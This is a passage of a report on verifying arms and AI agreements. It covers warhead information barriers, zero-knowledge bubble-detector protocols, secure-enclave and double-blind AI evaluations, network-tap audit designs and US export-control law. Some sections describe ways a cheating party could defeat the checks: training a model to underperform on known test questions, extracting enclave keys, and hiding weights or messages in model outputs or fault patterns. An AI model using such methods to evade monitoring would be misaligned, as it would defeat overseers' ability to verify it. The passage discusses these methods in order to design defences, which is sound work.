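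The Americans weren't allowed in the test room, so they watched each morning's tests on video that afternoon in a conference room elsewhere. To make sure the video was new, they gave the Russians an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's video. They also telephoned to ask the operators to wave at the camera.

The demonstration is good evidence that an information barrier can work, but nobody was trying to cheat it. The weakness of checking attributes is that an object can pass without being a warhead, as the 3.5-kilogram sample did when it got three green lights. The test containers also had grooves cut in them to signal that their contents weren't secret and that the machine could display full readings. A rigged machine could have used the same grooves as a cue to give accurate results. The Russians did fill in a groove and run one sample as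 though it were secret, but a single run gives little reason to trust the machine.

### The UK-Norway exercises

In 2007, Britain and Norway became the first nuclear and non-nuclear states to try to solve this problem together. Their joint paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), describes exercises in which they swapped roles. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear state dismantling one of its ten remaining bombs, and Britain played the inspectors from non-nuclear "Luvania". The bomb was a mock-up containing radioactive cobalt. Each country built an information barrier from a joint design, and both devices worked in the field in June 2009.

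The hosts took the inspectors' phones and watches, gave them numbered notepads and read their notes afterwards. They also supplied every instrument used in the secure area, and the exercise did not include any check on whether those instruments gave true readings.

In December 2010 the two countries tried again at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, this time with Norway inspecting. The British hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests rather than offer help. They withheld the building plans and wouldn't discuss how the container was made. According to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper by the two countries, the inspectors left with an incomplete picture of the site. They couldn't identify routes by which material might leave, or judge whether the host could fool the detector.

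This failure is more informative than the earlier success because ordinary secrecy about a building and a box spoiled the inspection, even though the two countries were allies and the weapon was imaginary. An information barrier protects what the detector measures, but the inspector still needs to know a good deal about everything around the detector.

The team tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, and by 2015 it had improved enough to identify weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. How to interpret its results for an unknown object in a working facility remained an unsolved problem.

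### Why neither side trusted the box

The Prover worries that the box secretly records or transmits the measurement, and the Verifier worries that it contains a hidden switch that turns the light green. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, shows how hard it is to satisfy both. If the IAEA had supplied the equipment, the Americans and Russians would have examined it using undisclosed methods, and the agency would then have had to make sure nobody had tampered with it. If they had rejected the equipment, they might have kept it without saying why.

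When the Prover supplies the box instead, the Verifier naturally doubts a measurement it isn't allowed to see. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, assumes that the Prover will always supply the box, because equipment in a nuclear plant has to meet the plant's own safety and security rules. Luke adds that the Prover puts protecting its secrets ahead of showing compliance.

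The Trilateral partners agreed to design, build and test the equipment together. Luke, who worked at an American weapons laboratory, found that adversaries could do this, but that it was slow and many of the staff changed along the way. As a further precaution, Britain and Norway used a device that came apart into modules. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to swap any module and then take the removed one away to examine. After a measurement, they could examine everything except the module that had processed the data, which is the one a cheat would most want to alter.

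Tests on known samples help too, but they show only how a device behaves during the tests. A hidden function could wait for a signal that the testers never send. There is still no accepted way to prove that a complicated electronic device has no such function, so some designers have tried to simplify the electronics. Britain and Norway used standard commercial parts, and American and Russian laboratories worked on a "trusted processor" (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, *Trusted Processor*, 2007). *Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) lists "vintage verification", which uses old electronics, among its topics. A chip from the 1970s may have only a few thousand transistors, few enough to inspect, and its makers could hardly have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later.

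### Measuring without recording the secret

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston went further and proposed removing the barrier. They argued in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that barriers make inspection systems complicated and hard to trust, and they published a fuller version in *Nature* in 2014. Their method compares warheads by shining neutrons through them in a way that keeps secret design information out of the result.

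Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, introduce the idea with marbles. Someone has two cups and wants to prove that both hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares two buckets, each holding 100 marbles minus the secret number, and lets the other person choose which cup to empty into which bucket. If both buckets then hold 100, either the cups matched or she had prepared the buckets for unequal cups and correctly guessed the other person's choice. She would guess correctly half the time, so they repeat the test until luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

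For warheads, the buckets are bubble detectors, tubes of droplets in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. They contain no electronics. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out the procedure, which in its simplest form compares one test item with one trusted warhead:

1. The two sides agree on a total, say 5,000 bubbles, which is what a detector would record with nothing in the beam.
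2. The Verifier announces the angles and detector positions it wants to measure.
3. The Prover, working alone, calculates how many bubbles a genuine warhead would add at each position. It exposes each detector to neutrons beforehand so that it already holds the rest of the 5,000.
4. The Prover brings two sets of these preloaded detectors, covered so that nobody can count the bubbles. The Verifier chooses which set to use on the trusted warhead and which on the test item.
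5. They shine the neutrons through both objects and count the bubbles.

Here is an invented example with two positions. In the fake, lead has replaced a denser metal and lets more neutrons through.

| Detector position | Preload | Added by a genuine warhead | Total | Added by the fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a thick part | 3,200 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 2,200 | 5,400 |
| Behind a thin part | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |

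Real counts vary at random, typically by about the square root of the total:

√5,000 ≈ 71

A genuine warhead of any design therefore gives 5,000, plus or minus about 71, at every position. The fake's 5,400 differs from 5,000 by more than five times that variation.

The variation between repeated measurements must not reveal the secret number either. The preload, like the bubbles added later, comes from a random shower of neutrons. Its variance of 3,200 adds to the other 1,800 for a total of 5,000, the same as the expected bubble count. If the Prover could load exactly 3,200 bubbles, only the 1,800 added later would vary, by about √1,800 ≈ 42. A Verifier who repeated the measurement could then calculate the secret number from the spread.

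The Verifier's choice in step 4 deters the Prover from making a special preload to match the fake. The Verifier would have an even chance of using that preload on the trusted warhead, and both objects would then give wrong totals. The Prover's chance of escaping detection in five consecutive tests is 1 in 32. A wrong total would also give away some of the Prover's secrets, because it reveals something about the preload.

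### From simulation to experiment

Glaser and colleagues ran simulations, with a total of only 1,000 bubbles, in which lead replaced the tungsten rings in a test object. With 60 to 65 detectors, their best test missed fewer than 1 per cent of these fakes, but 5 per cent of genuine objects failed and needed retesting. Detecting subtler changes requires more bubbles, because random variation falls from about 3.2 per cent of a count of 1,000 to 1.4 per cent of a count of 5,000.

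Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then tested the method on real objects (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, 2016). They arranged two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a cover, put seven preloaded detectors behind them, and counted a total of 1,191 bubbles over ten exposures.

| Object under the cover | Result |
|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | Counts scattered randomly around 1,191 |
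| Pattern reversed left to right | Clearly different |
| One steel cube added | Clearly different |
| One steel cube removed | Clearly different |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | Probably different (P = 0.013) |

In the last case, a matching object would produce a result at least that unusual about 13 times in 1,000. Philippe and colleagues suggest a stricter test or more repetitions for differences this small.

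They also calculate a cheat's odds when the Verifier compares nine items with one trusted warhead. Suppose all nine are fakes with matching preloads, and that a test using the wrong preload misses the problem 10 per cent of the time. There is a 1 in 10 chance that the one genuine preload goes to the one genuine warhead, so the chance of escaping is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19

One round like this might deter some governments, and three independent rounds would cut the chance to below 1 per cent.

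The experiment supports the physics well, but its inventors designed the fakes themselves, tested only one angle and neutron energy, and used no nuclear material. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2018), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, simulated a different technique, which uses neutrons at energies where particular isotopes absorb them strongly. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) showed experimentally that the technique was feasible and responded to both isotopes and shape.

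### What could still leak

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, reviewed the bubble method for Sandia, an American weapons laboratory. They point out that it only proves that objects are alike, so without a trusted warhead for comparison, every item could be an identical empty container. The trusted warhead must be present at every inspection, and somebody has to guard it between inspections.

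They also found that honest mistakes could expose secrets. If an object sits slightly out of line, its edges show up in the counts. If the neutron source fails to fire, the detectors still hold the preload, which is a negative picture of the warhead. The Verifier would surely want to see the system reject a fake before trusting it, but even that demonstration would reveal part of the preload.

The inventors have partial answers. Mixing up the detectors before counting would hide where any difference lay. Glaser and Goldston also suggest photographing the detectors after the measurement but leaving the film undeveloped. The Prover could then check privately that nothing had gone wrong before releasing the detectors, and the Verifier could compare them with the photographs to make sure nobody had changed them. This seems to handle accidents well, but it would let the Prover withhold an embarrassing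 result and call it a malfunction.

Marleau and colleagues were more impressed by the Verifier's last-minute choice, which could make other kinds of inspection more trustworthy even with imperfect equipment. Plans for verifying AI agreements already include a version of it, in which the Verifier picks the samples to re-run only after the Prover has committed to its records. The bubble detectors would be harder to adapt to AI. Warheads of one type are nearly identical, but training runs seldom are, and the detectors are too slow to monitor the traffic between AI chips. Equipment for AI agreements will almost certainly need modern electronics, which are the hardest kind to trust.

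### Has a treaty used any of this?

No treaty has used an information barrier or a zero-knowledge measurement to confirm a warhead. The nearest precedent is the neutron check under the INF Treaty, which compared readings from closed missile canisters with a reference reading, but it was meant to distinguish types of missile, not to confirm warheads. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), published by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, describes an April 2026 workshop at which warhead confirmation was still a tabletop exercise.

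Mayhew's explanation is that governments don't pay for verification research when no agreement is in sight, and when they do want one, they lose interest before the equipment is ready. The Trilateral Initiative worked on the problem for six years but lost political support before it could finish. Baker draws a similar lesson for AI and recommends developing privacy-preserving inspection methods before governments need them.

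## Pilot tests for AI: enclaves, escrow and neutral data centres

In August 2026 outside evaluators tested one of Google's AI models without seeing its weights or letting Google see their questions. No treaty yet gives warhead inspectors a comparable method. The AI work has moved faster, partly because companies want the same technology to protect their customers' data.

All such arrangements put something between the Verifier and the secret, and they differ mainly in whom the two sides have to trust.

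| Arrangement | Whom the two sides must trust, and with what | What happens if that trust fails |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral person | An expert, with everything they read and with an honest verdict | The Prover can't take back what the expert learned, or the Verifier accepts a false verdict |
| Escrow | A custodian and the holders of the keys, with complete copies of logs or weights | A thief or a rival gets the whole copy |
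| Secure enclave | The chip's maker, with the keys that vouch for it, and the software inside | Someone reads the data, or forges proof that the agreed program ran |
| Neutral data centre | The guards and each side's own computer, with unencrypted samples and usually the weights | One side copies the data or rigs the result |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software, but no outsider with the data | A flaw lets the Prover prove something false, or reveals what the proof should hide |

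### People and custodians

A neutral expert is the simplest option. AI developers already let evaluators read secrets under confidentiality agreements, and two governments could look for someone they both accept. Unlike a fixed program, an expert can investigate anything odd. But the Prover depends on the expert's discretion for years afterwards, and the Verifier has to accept a verdict it can't check.

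Escrow means leaving something valuable with a custodian, who releases it only in agreed circumstances. Software suppliers sometimes deposit their source code this way so that customers can still maintain a product if the supplier goes bankrupt. Under an AI agreement, a custodian could hold the training logs and release them after a formal accusation. A cryptographic commitment already stops the Prover from altering a log, so escrow would mainly stop the Prover from destroying the log and claiming it was lost by accident.

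The custodian doesn't have to be able to read the log. The Prover can encrypt it and split the key. To split a secret digit, say 7, it picks a random digit, say 4, and gives that to one holder and 3 to the other. Each holder's digit fits every possible secret, but together they add up to 7. (If the sum passes 9, they keep only the last digit.)

It is hard to decide who should hold the parts of the key. If the Prover keeps one, it can refuse to open the log when accused, but if the custodian and the Verifier can open the log without the Prover, they can also do so without an accusation. Every way of splitting the key carries one of these risks. Escrowing weights seems too risky in most cases, since a single breach gives away the model. Old logs are better suited to escrow because some of their contents go out of date.

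### How a user checks an enclave

The main pilots so far have used secure enclaves. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how someone who doesn't trust the owner of a machine can still use it safely:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. It also publishes certificates, so anyone can recognise a genuine chip's signature.
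2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory. The machine's owner sees only scrambled data.
3. The chip takes a hash of each layer of software as it loads and signs the results.
4. The user compares these hashes with those of software it has already examined, and sends its data only if they match. The user's request includes a fresh random number, so the owner can't answer with an old report.

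The comparison in step 4 means little unless the user can rebuild the software from its source code and get the same hash. Otherwise the user knows that the machine is running some fixed program, but not which one.

Two parties can also share an enclave. In a classic puzzle, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running it, and each send in their balance. The program outputs who is richer and deletes everything. In an AI evaluation, the private inputs are the model and the test questions instead of the two balances.

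AI evaluations are harder because the programs contain secrets too. A developer may not want to show an evaluator the code that runs its model, but the evaluator needs to know that the code won't send out the questions. Trask and colleagues' solution is to let the developer black out parts of the code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere.

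### The 2024 test with a stand-in model

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, first tried evaluating AI in a secure enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that neither Anthropic nor the institute risked a real secret. GPT-2, an open model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The enclave used an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud.

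Each side first supplied a dummy version of its material, with the right format but invented contents, so that a researcher could write the test program without seeing anything secret. Both sides then read and approved the program. With everyone on one call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the data, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the rest went to steps done by people.

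Harack thinks developers and governments could apply this approach at scale today. That seems optimistic given this test, which measured how quickly two organisations could agree on a calculation, not how well the enclave would resist an attack. The researcher also saw the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally keep secret. Splitting a large model across many enclaves would create new leaks, because the timing of messages between chips can reveal how the model works.

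### Why the test questions need protection

If an evaluator sends its questions to the developer's ordinary online service, as a customer would, the developer will have them. Even an honest developer might accidentally include them in the training data of its next model, which would inflate that model's score. Trask and colleagues cite a study of 31 models that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of them.

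Under a treaty, the Prover might want a lower score. If the agreement banned models that can help design a biological weapon, a Prover who knew the test questions could train its model to fail them while keeping the dangerous ability. The questions may also contain dangerous knowledge themselves, and they take time to replace, so if they leak, the Verifier may have no reliable test for months.

### The double-blind evaluation of August 2026

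On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test with real secrets on both sides in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight commercial model whose weights Google does not publish, and ran on a single H100 in Google's own cloud.

In one of the two evaluations, AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used questions from MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks. The questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered dangers including weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. In the other evaluation, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google saw neither the questions nor the answers, according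 to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

Trask and colleagues' main result is that two organisations were willing to put valuable material into the same machine and completed an evaluation on it. They report no scores. They say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and reading code, rather than computing power, since enclaves slow the chips by less than 5 per cent.

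The evaluators still had to trust Google in three ways. First, they could not inspect some of Google's code for running Gemini or check it against an approved list, because the code uses proprietary functions and replacing them all would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Second, outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because the process uses private signing keys. Third, Google's own service checked and signed the report on what the enclave was running.

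This was a reasonable compromise between partners, but a treaty Verifier could hardly accept it from a Prover that owned the building, wrote the hidden code and vouched for the result. The test was also small. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, while a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter needs 1,000 gigabytes, or at least 13 such chips. The partners plan to try larger clusters next.

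### Why a rival state might not accept an enclave

Commercial enclaves protect customers from a dishonest administrator at a cloud company, who can run software on the machine but would have trouble taking it apart under the eyes of security cameras. A state that owns the data centre can take as many chips apart as it likes. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers it fairly easy for such a state to extract keys by attaching a device to the wires between a processor and its memory. (TEE, for trusted execution environment, is the technical name for an enclave.)

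The manufacturers' keys are an even more serious weakness. Anyone who can certify a chip's key can forge a report that any program is running, even without having the chip. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which make the main commercial enclaves, are all American. Beijing would have to trust that none of them would ever help Washington, and Washington would have the same problem with a Chinese supplier. Neither could resolve its doubts by inspecting the chips, because outsiders have little access to their design and manufacture.

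An enclave's reports also cover only the program inside it. The owner could run a forbidden program elsewhere on the same machine, and the reports would still be true. Gloria Z calculates that if 1 per cent of the work at a 10,000-chip site escaped notice, the hidden work would add up to 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. The threshold in the running example is a hundred times higher, so reaching it this way would take about 30 years at a site that size. At a site with a million chips, it would take a few months.

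Gloria Z nevertheless sees a future for enclaves in verification. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use them to keep people's AI requests private, so companies have a commercial reason to fix the weaknesses. Some projects also publish their security chip designs for anyone to examine, which should reduce the number of ordinary bugs. Publishing designs is less likely to produce a chip that can withstand a hostile government with its own laboratory, because few customers would pay for one.

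### The network-tap design

Another answer is to do without any chip that both sides trust. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system in which each side trusts only its own computer, and guards watch all the equipment. Cankaya works at MIRI and presents the design as a draft for others to attack. It would work like this:

1. The two sides seal off a group of chips, so that every cable to the outside passes through a network tap. For inference, a group might have a few hundred chips.
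2. The tap turns the passing data into hashes and sends them out along an optical fibre. A splitter sends an identical copy to the Prover, who recalculates the hashes and so confirms that the tap is sending nothing else.
3. The Verifier stores the hashes. The Prover stores the data, along with a list of what each stretch of traffic was, such as an answer to a customer.
4. Later, the Verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
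5. The Prover brings the matching data into a sealed room on its own site. The room has at least three computers, one each from the Prover, the Verifier and a third party. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the work and tests whether it followed the rules.
6. If the computers agree, a result in a fixed format leaves the room, and both sides see it.

If the Prover can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the re-run gives a different answer, the Prover may have lied or a machine may have malfunctioned, so the two sides investigate. If the computers disagree with one another, no result leaves the room.

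The sealed room is a small neutral data centre, perhaps only three racks of equipment. The Prover can't fake a pass because the Verifier's computer has to agree. That computer can't send out secrets because the Prover sees everything that leaves. Both sides have to inspect the splitters, but these are simple. The most basic kind is just glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

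A rigged computer might still hide a message in the exact timing or shape of its signals. To prevent this, the Prover receives each outgoing signal and sends a fresh version at a pace the Prover sets, while the Verifier checks a copy to make sure the Prover hasn't changed its content.

Re-running AI work takes powerful chips, which are too complicated to inspect. Cankaya proposes giving such a chip the inputs but not the answer the Prover claims. A small, simple computer then compares the chip's answer with the Prover's. A rigged chip can't copy an answer it has never received, so the easiest way for it to pass is to do the calculation.

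If the room is on the Prover's site, confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form, but every monitored site needs a room and guards. A single shared centre would be easier to guard, but the Prover would have to send its secrets there. In either case, random sampling keeps most customer records out of the room, but the weights still have to go in because the computers need the whole model to re-run even one answer.

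The design suits inference better than training. Chips that train one model together exchange so much data that the two sides would have to seal off the whole cluster or build much faster taps. The Prover would also have to store customers' conversations for as long as the Verifier could ask about them, which creates a new target for thieves. But the Verifier can have old records re-examined with better software without holding them, which partly answers Daley's worry about what a Verifier might learn from stored records years later.

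The system collects far more than the single total needed in the running example. Cankaya argues that totals are too coarse to catch secret AI development, so the system should be able to identify every piece of work. That is a good reason to build it for an agreement on how states use AI, but an agreement that only requires counting operations might not need as much.

### How many records to check

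As with re-running training steps, the Verifier can check a random sample. If a share p of the records is false and the Verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.001 (0.1 per cent) and n = 3,000, this is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.05 = 0.95

| Share of records that are false | 300 checks | 3,000 checks | 30,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
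| 1 per cent | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1 per cent | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01 per cent | 3% | 26% | 95% |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of false records and hardly at all on the total number. Very large sites therefore need few extra checks, but even a small share of their records can be a large number. Cankaya gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. Even 0.01 per cent of that is 1.7 million requests, and 3,000 checks would probably miss them on any one day. If the cheating continued for ten days, with 3,000 new checks each day, the chance of catching it would be 95 per cent.

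The calculation assumes that a check always recognises a false record. It also covers only traffic that passed through a tap.

Hardware faults can also make honest records fail to match. If this happens to one honest record in 10,000, a Verifier making 3,000 checks a day will find an innocent mismatch about one day in four. Treating each one as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but ignoring them would give cheats an excuse. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to measure the normal error rate beforehand and agree on how an investigation would proceed.

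### What a yes or no gives away

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, but a series of answers can reveal a figure almost exactly. If the Verifier can ask whether a training run stayed below any threshold it chooses, it could start with the middle of the plausible range and keep halving the range that remains. Twenty answers would narrow the run's total down to about a millionth of the original range. The agreement therefore has to fix the questions in advance as well as the form of the answers.

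The Verifier could also learn a secret by planting a fault. Its computer in the sealed room handles the Prover's real data, and the computer's makers could have programmed it to give a wrong answer whenever, say, a certain secret setting is an odd number. The computers' answers would then differ, no result would come out, and the Verifier would know that the setting was odd.

A leakage budget limits this trick. The two sides agree on how many unexplained faults they will tolerate, and investigate if there are more. Suppose they hold 1,000 audits a year. With no limit, each audit could either fail or succeed on purpose, which would leak up to 1,000 bits a year. At that rate, a key idea that fits in a paragraph of 8,000 bits would take eight years. If they tolerate no more than five faults, the number of possible patterns is about

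8.3 × 10¹² ≈ 2⁴³

The faults could then leak at most 43 bits a year, so leaking the paragraph would take nearly two centuries. Five faults can carry more than five bits because the Verifier also learns from which audits failed. But 43 bits could be enough to answer a few well-chosen questions, such as whether a model uses a particular technique. Cankaya warns that leaks of fewer than ten bits could matter when a computer has access to weights and customer data.

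Hidden messages can also help the Prover. If it secretly trained a model inside a sealed cluster, it would have to get the weights out past the taps, and it could hide them in answers to customers. As with training runs, an auditor who re-runs an answer has to allow for small differences, and these leave room for a message. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that a Prover could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At 2,000 tokens a second from each of 200,000 chips, that comes to

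0.1 × 2,000 × 200,000 = 40 million bits a second

This is enough to smuggle out a 1,000-gigabyte model in under three days. To prevent this, the re-run must match the original exactly, which requires the Prover to log details such as how many requests each chip handled at once. Researchers have achieved exact matches under fixed conditions, but a treaty would need them across whole data centres.

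### The cost of zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for the sealed room, because the Prover could do the checking itself and hand over only the proof. The obstacle is the computing time needed to generate the proofs. Cankaya bases an estimate on zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. The chip could process the tokens in well under a second, so the proof took thousands of times as long.

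Proving an entire training run this way is infeasible. In zkLLM's tests, proving time rose roughly with the square root of the model's size. If that held for a trillion-parameter model, proving the predictions for all 17 trillion tokens in the running example would take 29,000 such chips about 64 years, and proving the corrections to the weights would take even longer. Newer proof systems and chips may be considerably faster, but they would have to be hundreds of times faster to prove even the predictions within the run's 100 days.

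Random checks take much less computing power. One chip can produce about 108 of these proofs a day, so 3,000 proofs a day would take 28 chips. The same number of proofs for a model 100 times larger would take about 280 chips, or 0.14 per cent of a 200,000-chip fleet.

These figures are for answers from a finished model, not for training. The usual methods also require the Prover to publish the model's architecture, although researchers have found a way to hide it for some image-recognition models. The proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips round fractions, so a proof may not match the original calculation exactly. Even a perfect proof shows only that the Prover's records are consistent with its claim, so the Verifier would still need taps, or something like them, to know that the records came from the real machines.

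### Hardware pilots

Nobody has yet built the whole tap system. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their tap to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus some fairly cheap parts.

Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot uses DiFR, which checks whether an answer came from the claimed model while allowing for rounding differences. Amodo has also begun experimenting with memory wiping, in which the Verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it back to confirm that the memory held nothing else. Cankaya describes that work as early-stage.

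The startup Lucid Computing has set up a testbed where an independent team tries to defeat the equipment. According to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the first version has two servers with eight H100 chips each and tests three claims, including one about where the computing takes place. The attackers write their own test plan, which Lucid doesn't see in advance, and the results will be public even if the equipment fails. Lucid also offers researchers free use of a caged area in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California. The cage had one cabinet installed, and Lucid could not promise any AI chips, according to its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*.

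The two companies have described their equipment and plans, but not yet how well the equipment resists attack. Lucid's arrangement should produce the more useful evidence, because the people who built the equipment don't choose the attacks. But its 16 chips are far fewer than the 29,000 in the running example, and the attackers won't have a government's budget or years to prepare.

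## Legal texts: export controls and secrecy laws that would stop a foreign inspector

An inspection that works technically may still be illegal. The United States and China both restrict what companies and officials may show to foreigners, and neither wrote its rules with the other's arms inspectors in mind. Suppose a Chinese government inspector visits a commercial data centre in Virginia in December 2026 to check a declared training run, and an American inspector later visits a site in China in return.

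### When looking and talking count as exporting

*Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, treats a company's release of technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A release to a Chinese-born inspector who had since become a French citizen would count as an export to France, so an international inspectorate could avoid some licences through its choice of staff.

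A release to a foreign visitor can happen through inspection or conversation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) counted any visual inspection of American equipment and facilities as a release. Since a 2016 revision, an inspection counts only if it reveals technology or source code, and "technology" roughly means the information someone needs to develop, make or use a product. Letting an inspector walk past the racks and count chips is therefore probably not a release, but explaining how the chips work may well be. A release can also happen when a visitor reads specifications or plans, according to *Deemed Export*, a guide from SLAC, a Californian physics laboratory.

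A release is unlawful only if some other rule requires a licence for that technology and the company doesn't have one. Much of what an AI inspector would want to see requires no such licence.

| What the inspector sees in Virginia | Position under US export law in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Racks, cables and the number of chips | Probably not a release |
| How an advanced AI chip is designed or made | A release of controlled technology |
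| Source code of the training program | A release, but the control list has no category for training code as such |
| The same program in machine-readable form only | Not a deemed export |
| Model weights | No dedicated control since 19 November 2026 |
| A properly encrypted training log | Not a release, unless the inspector also gets the key |
| A hash, or a yes or no | Probably not technology at all |

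As of June 2026, eCFR's *Regional stability*, the section of the federal regulations that controls AI chips, exempted deemed exports from the special licence requirements for these chips and their technology. This is presumably because American chip companies employ many foreign engineers. Other controls can still apply to the same technology. The newest transistor designs have a much narrower exemption that leaves out most Chinese citizens, but a data-centre inspector does not need to know how a factory makes transistors.

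The exemption also doesn't cover taking or sending information out of the country. If the inspector flies home with notes on a controlled chip or emails them to Beijing, that is an ordinary export and needs a licence. An inspector who couldn't report back would be of little use to the Verifier, so an agreement would have to settle what may leave the country as well as what an inspector may see. Stricter rules could apply if the inspector worked for a Chinese military or intelligence agency, or for an organisation on one of the Commerce Department's blacklists.

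### The rule on model weights and its withdrawal

For a time, American law did control model weights, the most valuable thing in the building. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, required a licence to export the weights of certain advanced models to any country. The control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the running example. It did not cover models whose weights anyone could download, or closed models less powerful than the best of these open models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. An exception let companies based in the United States and some allied countries export weights to most destinations without a licence.

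A Chinese inspector would have needed a licence to see the weights, even in Virginia. The rule exempted deemed exports only when the recipient was a permanent employee of a company from the United States or a listed ally, and an inspector would not be employed by any company at the site.

In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, but did not repeal it. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained legally in effect until Commerce formally rescinded it. Commerce did so on 19 November 2026, when a new rule removed the category for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains.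 For those eighteen months, a company that showed its weights to a Chinese inspector would have broken a rule that officials had been told not to enforce, so anyone who read only the regulations would have badly overestimated the barrier.

American export law now protects the design of an AI chip more closely than the model trained on it. The model's weights are still a trade secret, and their owner can refuse to show them to anyone. But that refusal would be the company's choice, and a treaty with suitable legislation could override it.

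### Remote access, encrypted files and keys

Some inspections could be done remotely. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that the department took a similar view of foreigners using software on an American server, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. On that reasoning, a Chinese Verifier could probably send test questions to a model in Virginia without anyone needing a licence.

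The November rule narrows this position. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit for one data centre, or for several linked ones, is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

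12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is under 3 per cent of the chips in the running example, and a few racks of newer chips would exceed it. A neutral data centre in a third country that re-ran work for Chinese developers might therefore need a licence for its American chips, depending on whom officials considered its customer.

The rules on encryption suit some of the designs in the AI pilots. Sending or storing unclassified technology is not an export if strong encryption protects it from end to end and nobody deliberately stores it in China or another embargoed country. Having access to the encrypted file does not count as a release either. A developer could therefore leave an encrypted training log with a custodian in, say, Switzerland. But the exemption also requires that no third party receive "the means of decryption", and anyone who hands over a password knowing that this would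 lead to an unauthorised release needs the same permission as for handing over the technology. It is unclear whether one part of a split key counts as a means of decryption, since it cannot decrypt anything by itself. If the log contained controlled technology, a careful lawyer would want the agreement to settle this question before anyone deposited the log.

### Classified rooms and confidential files

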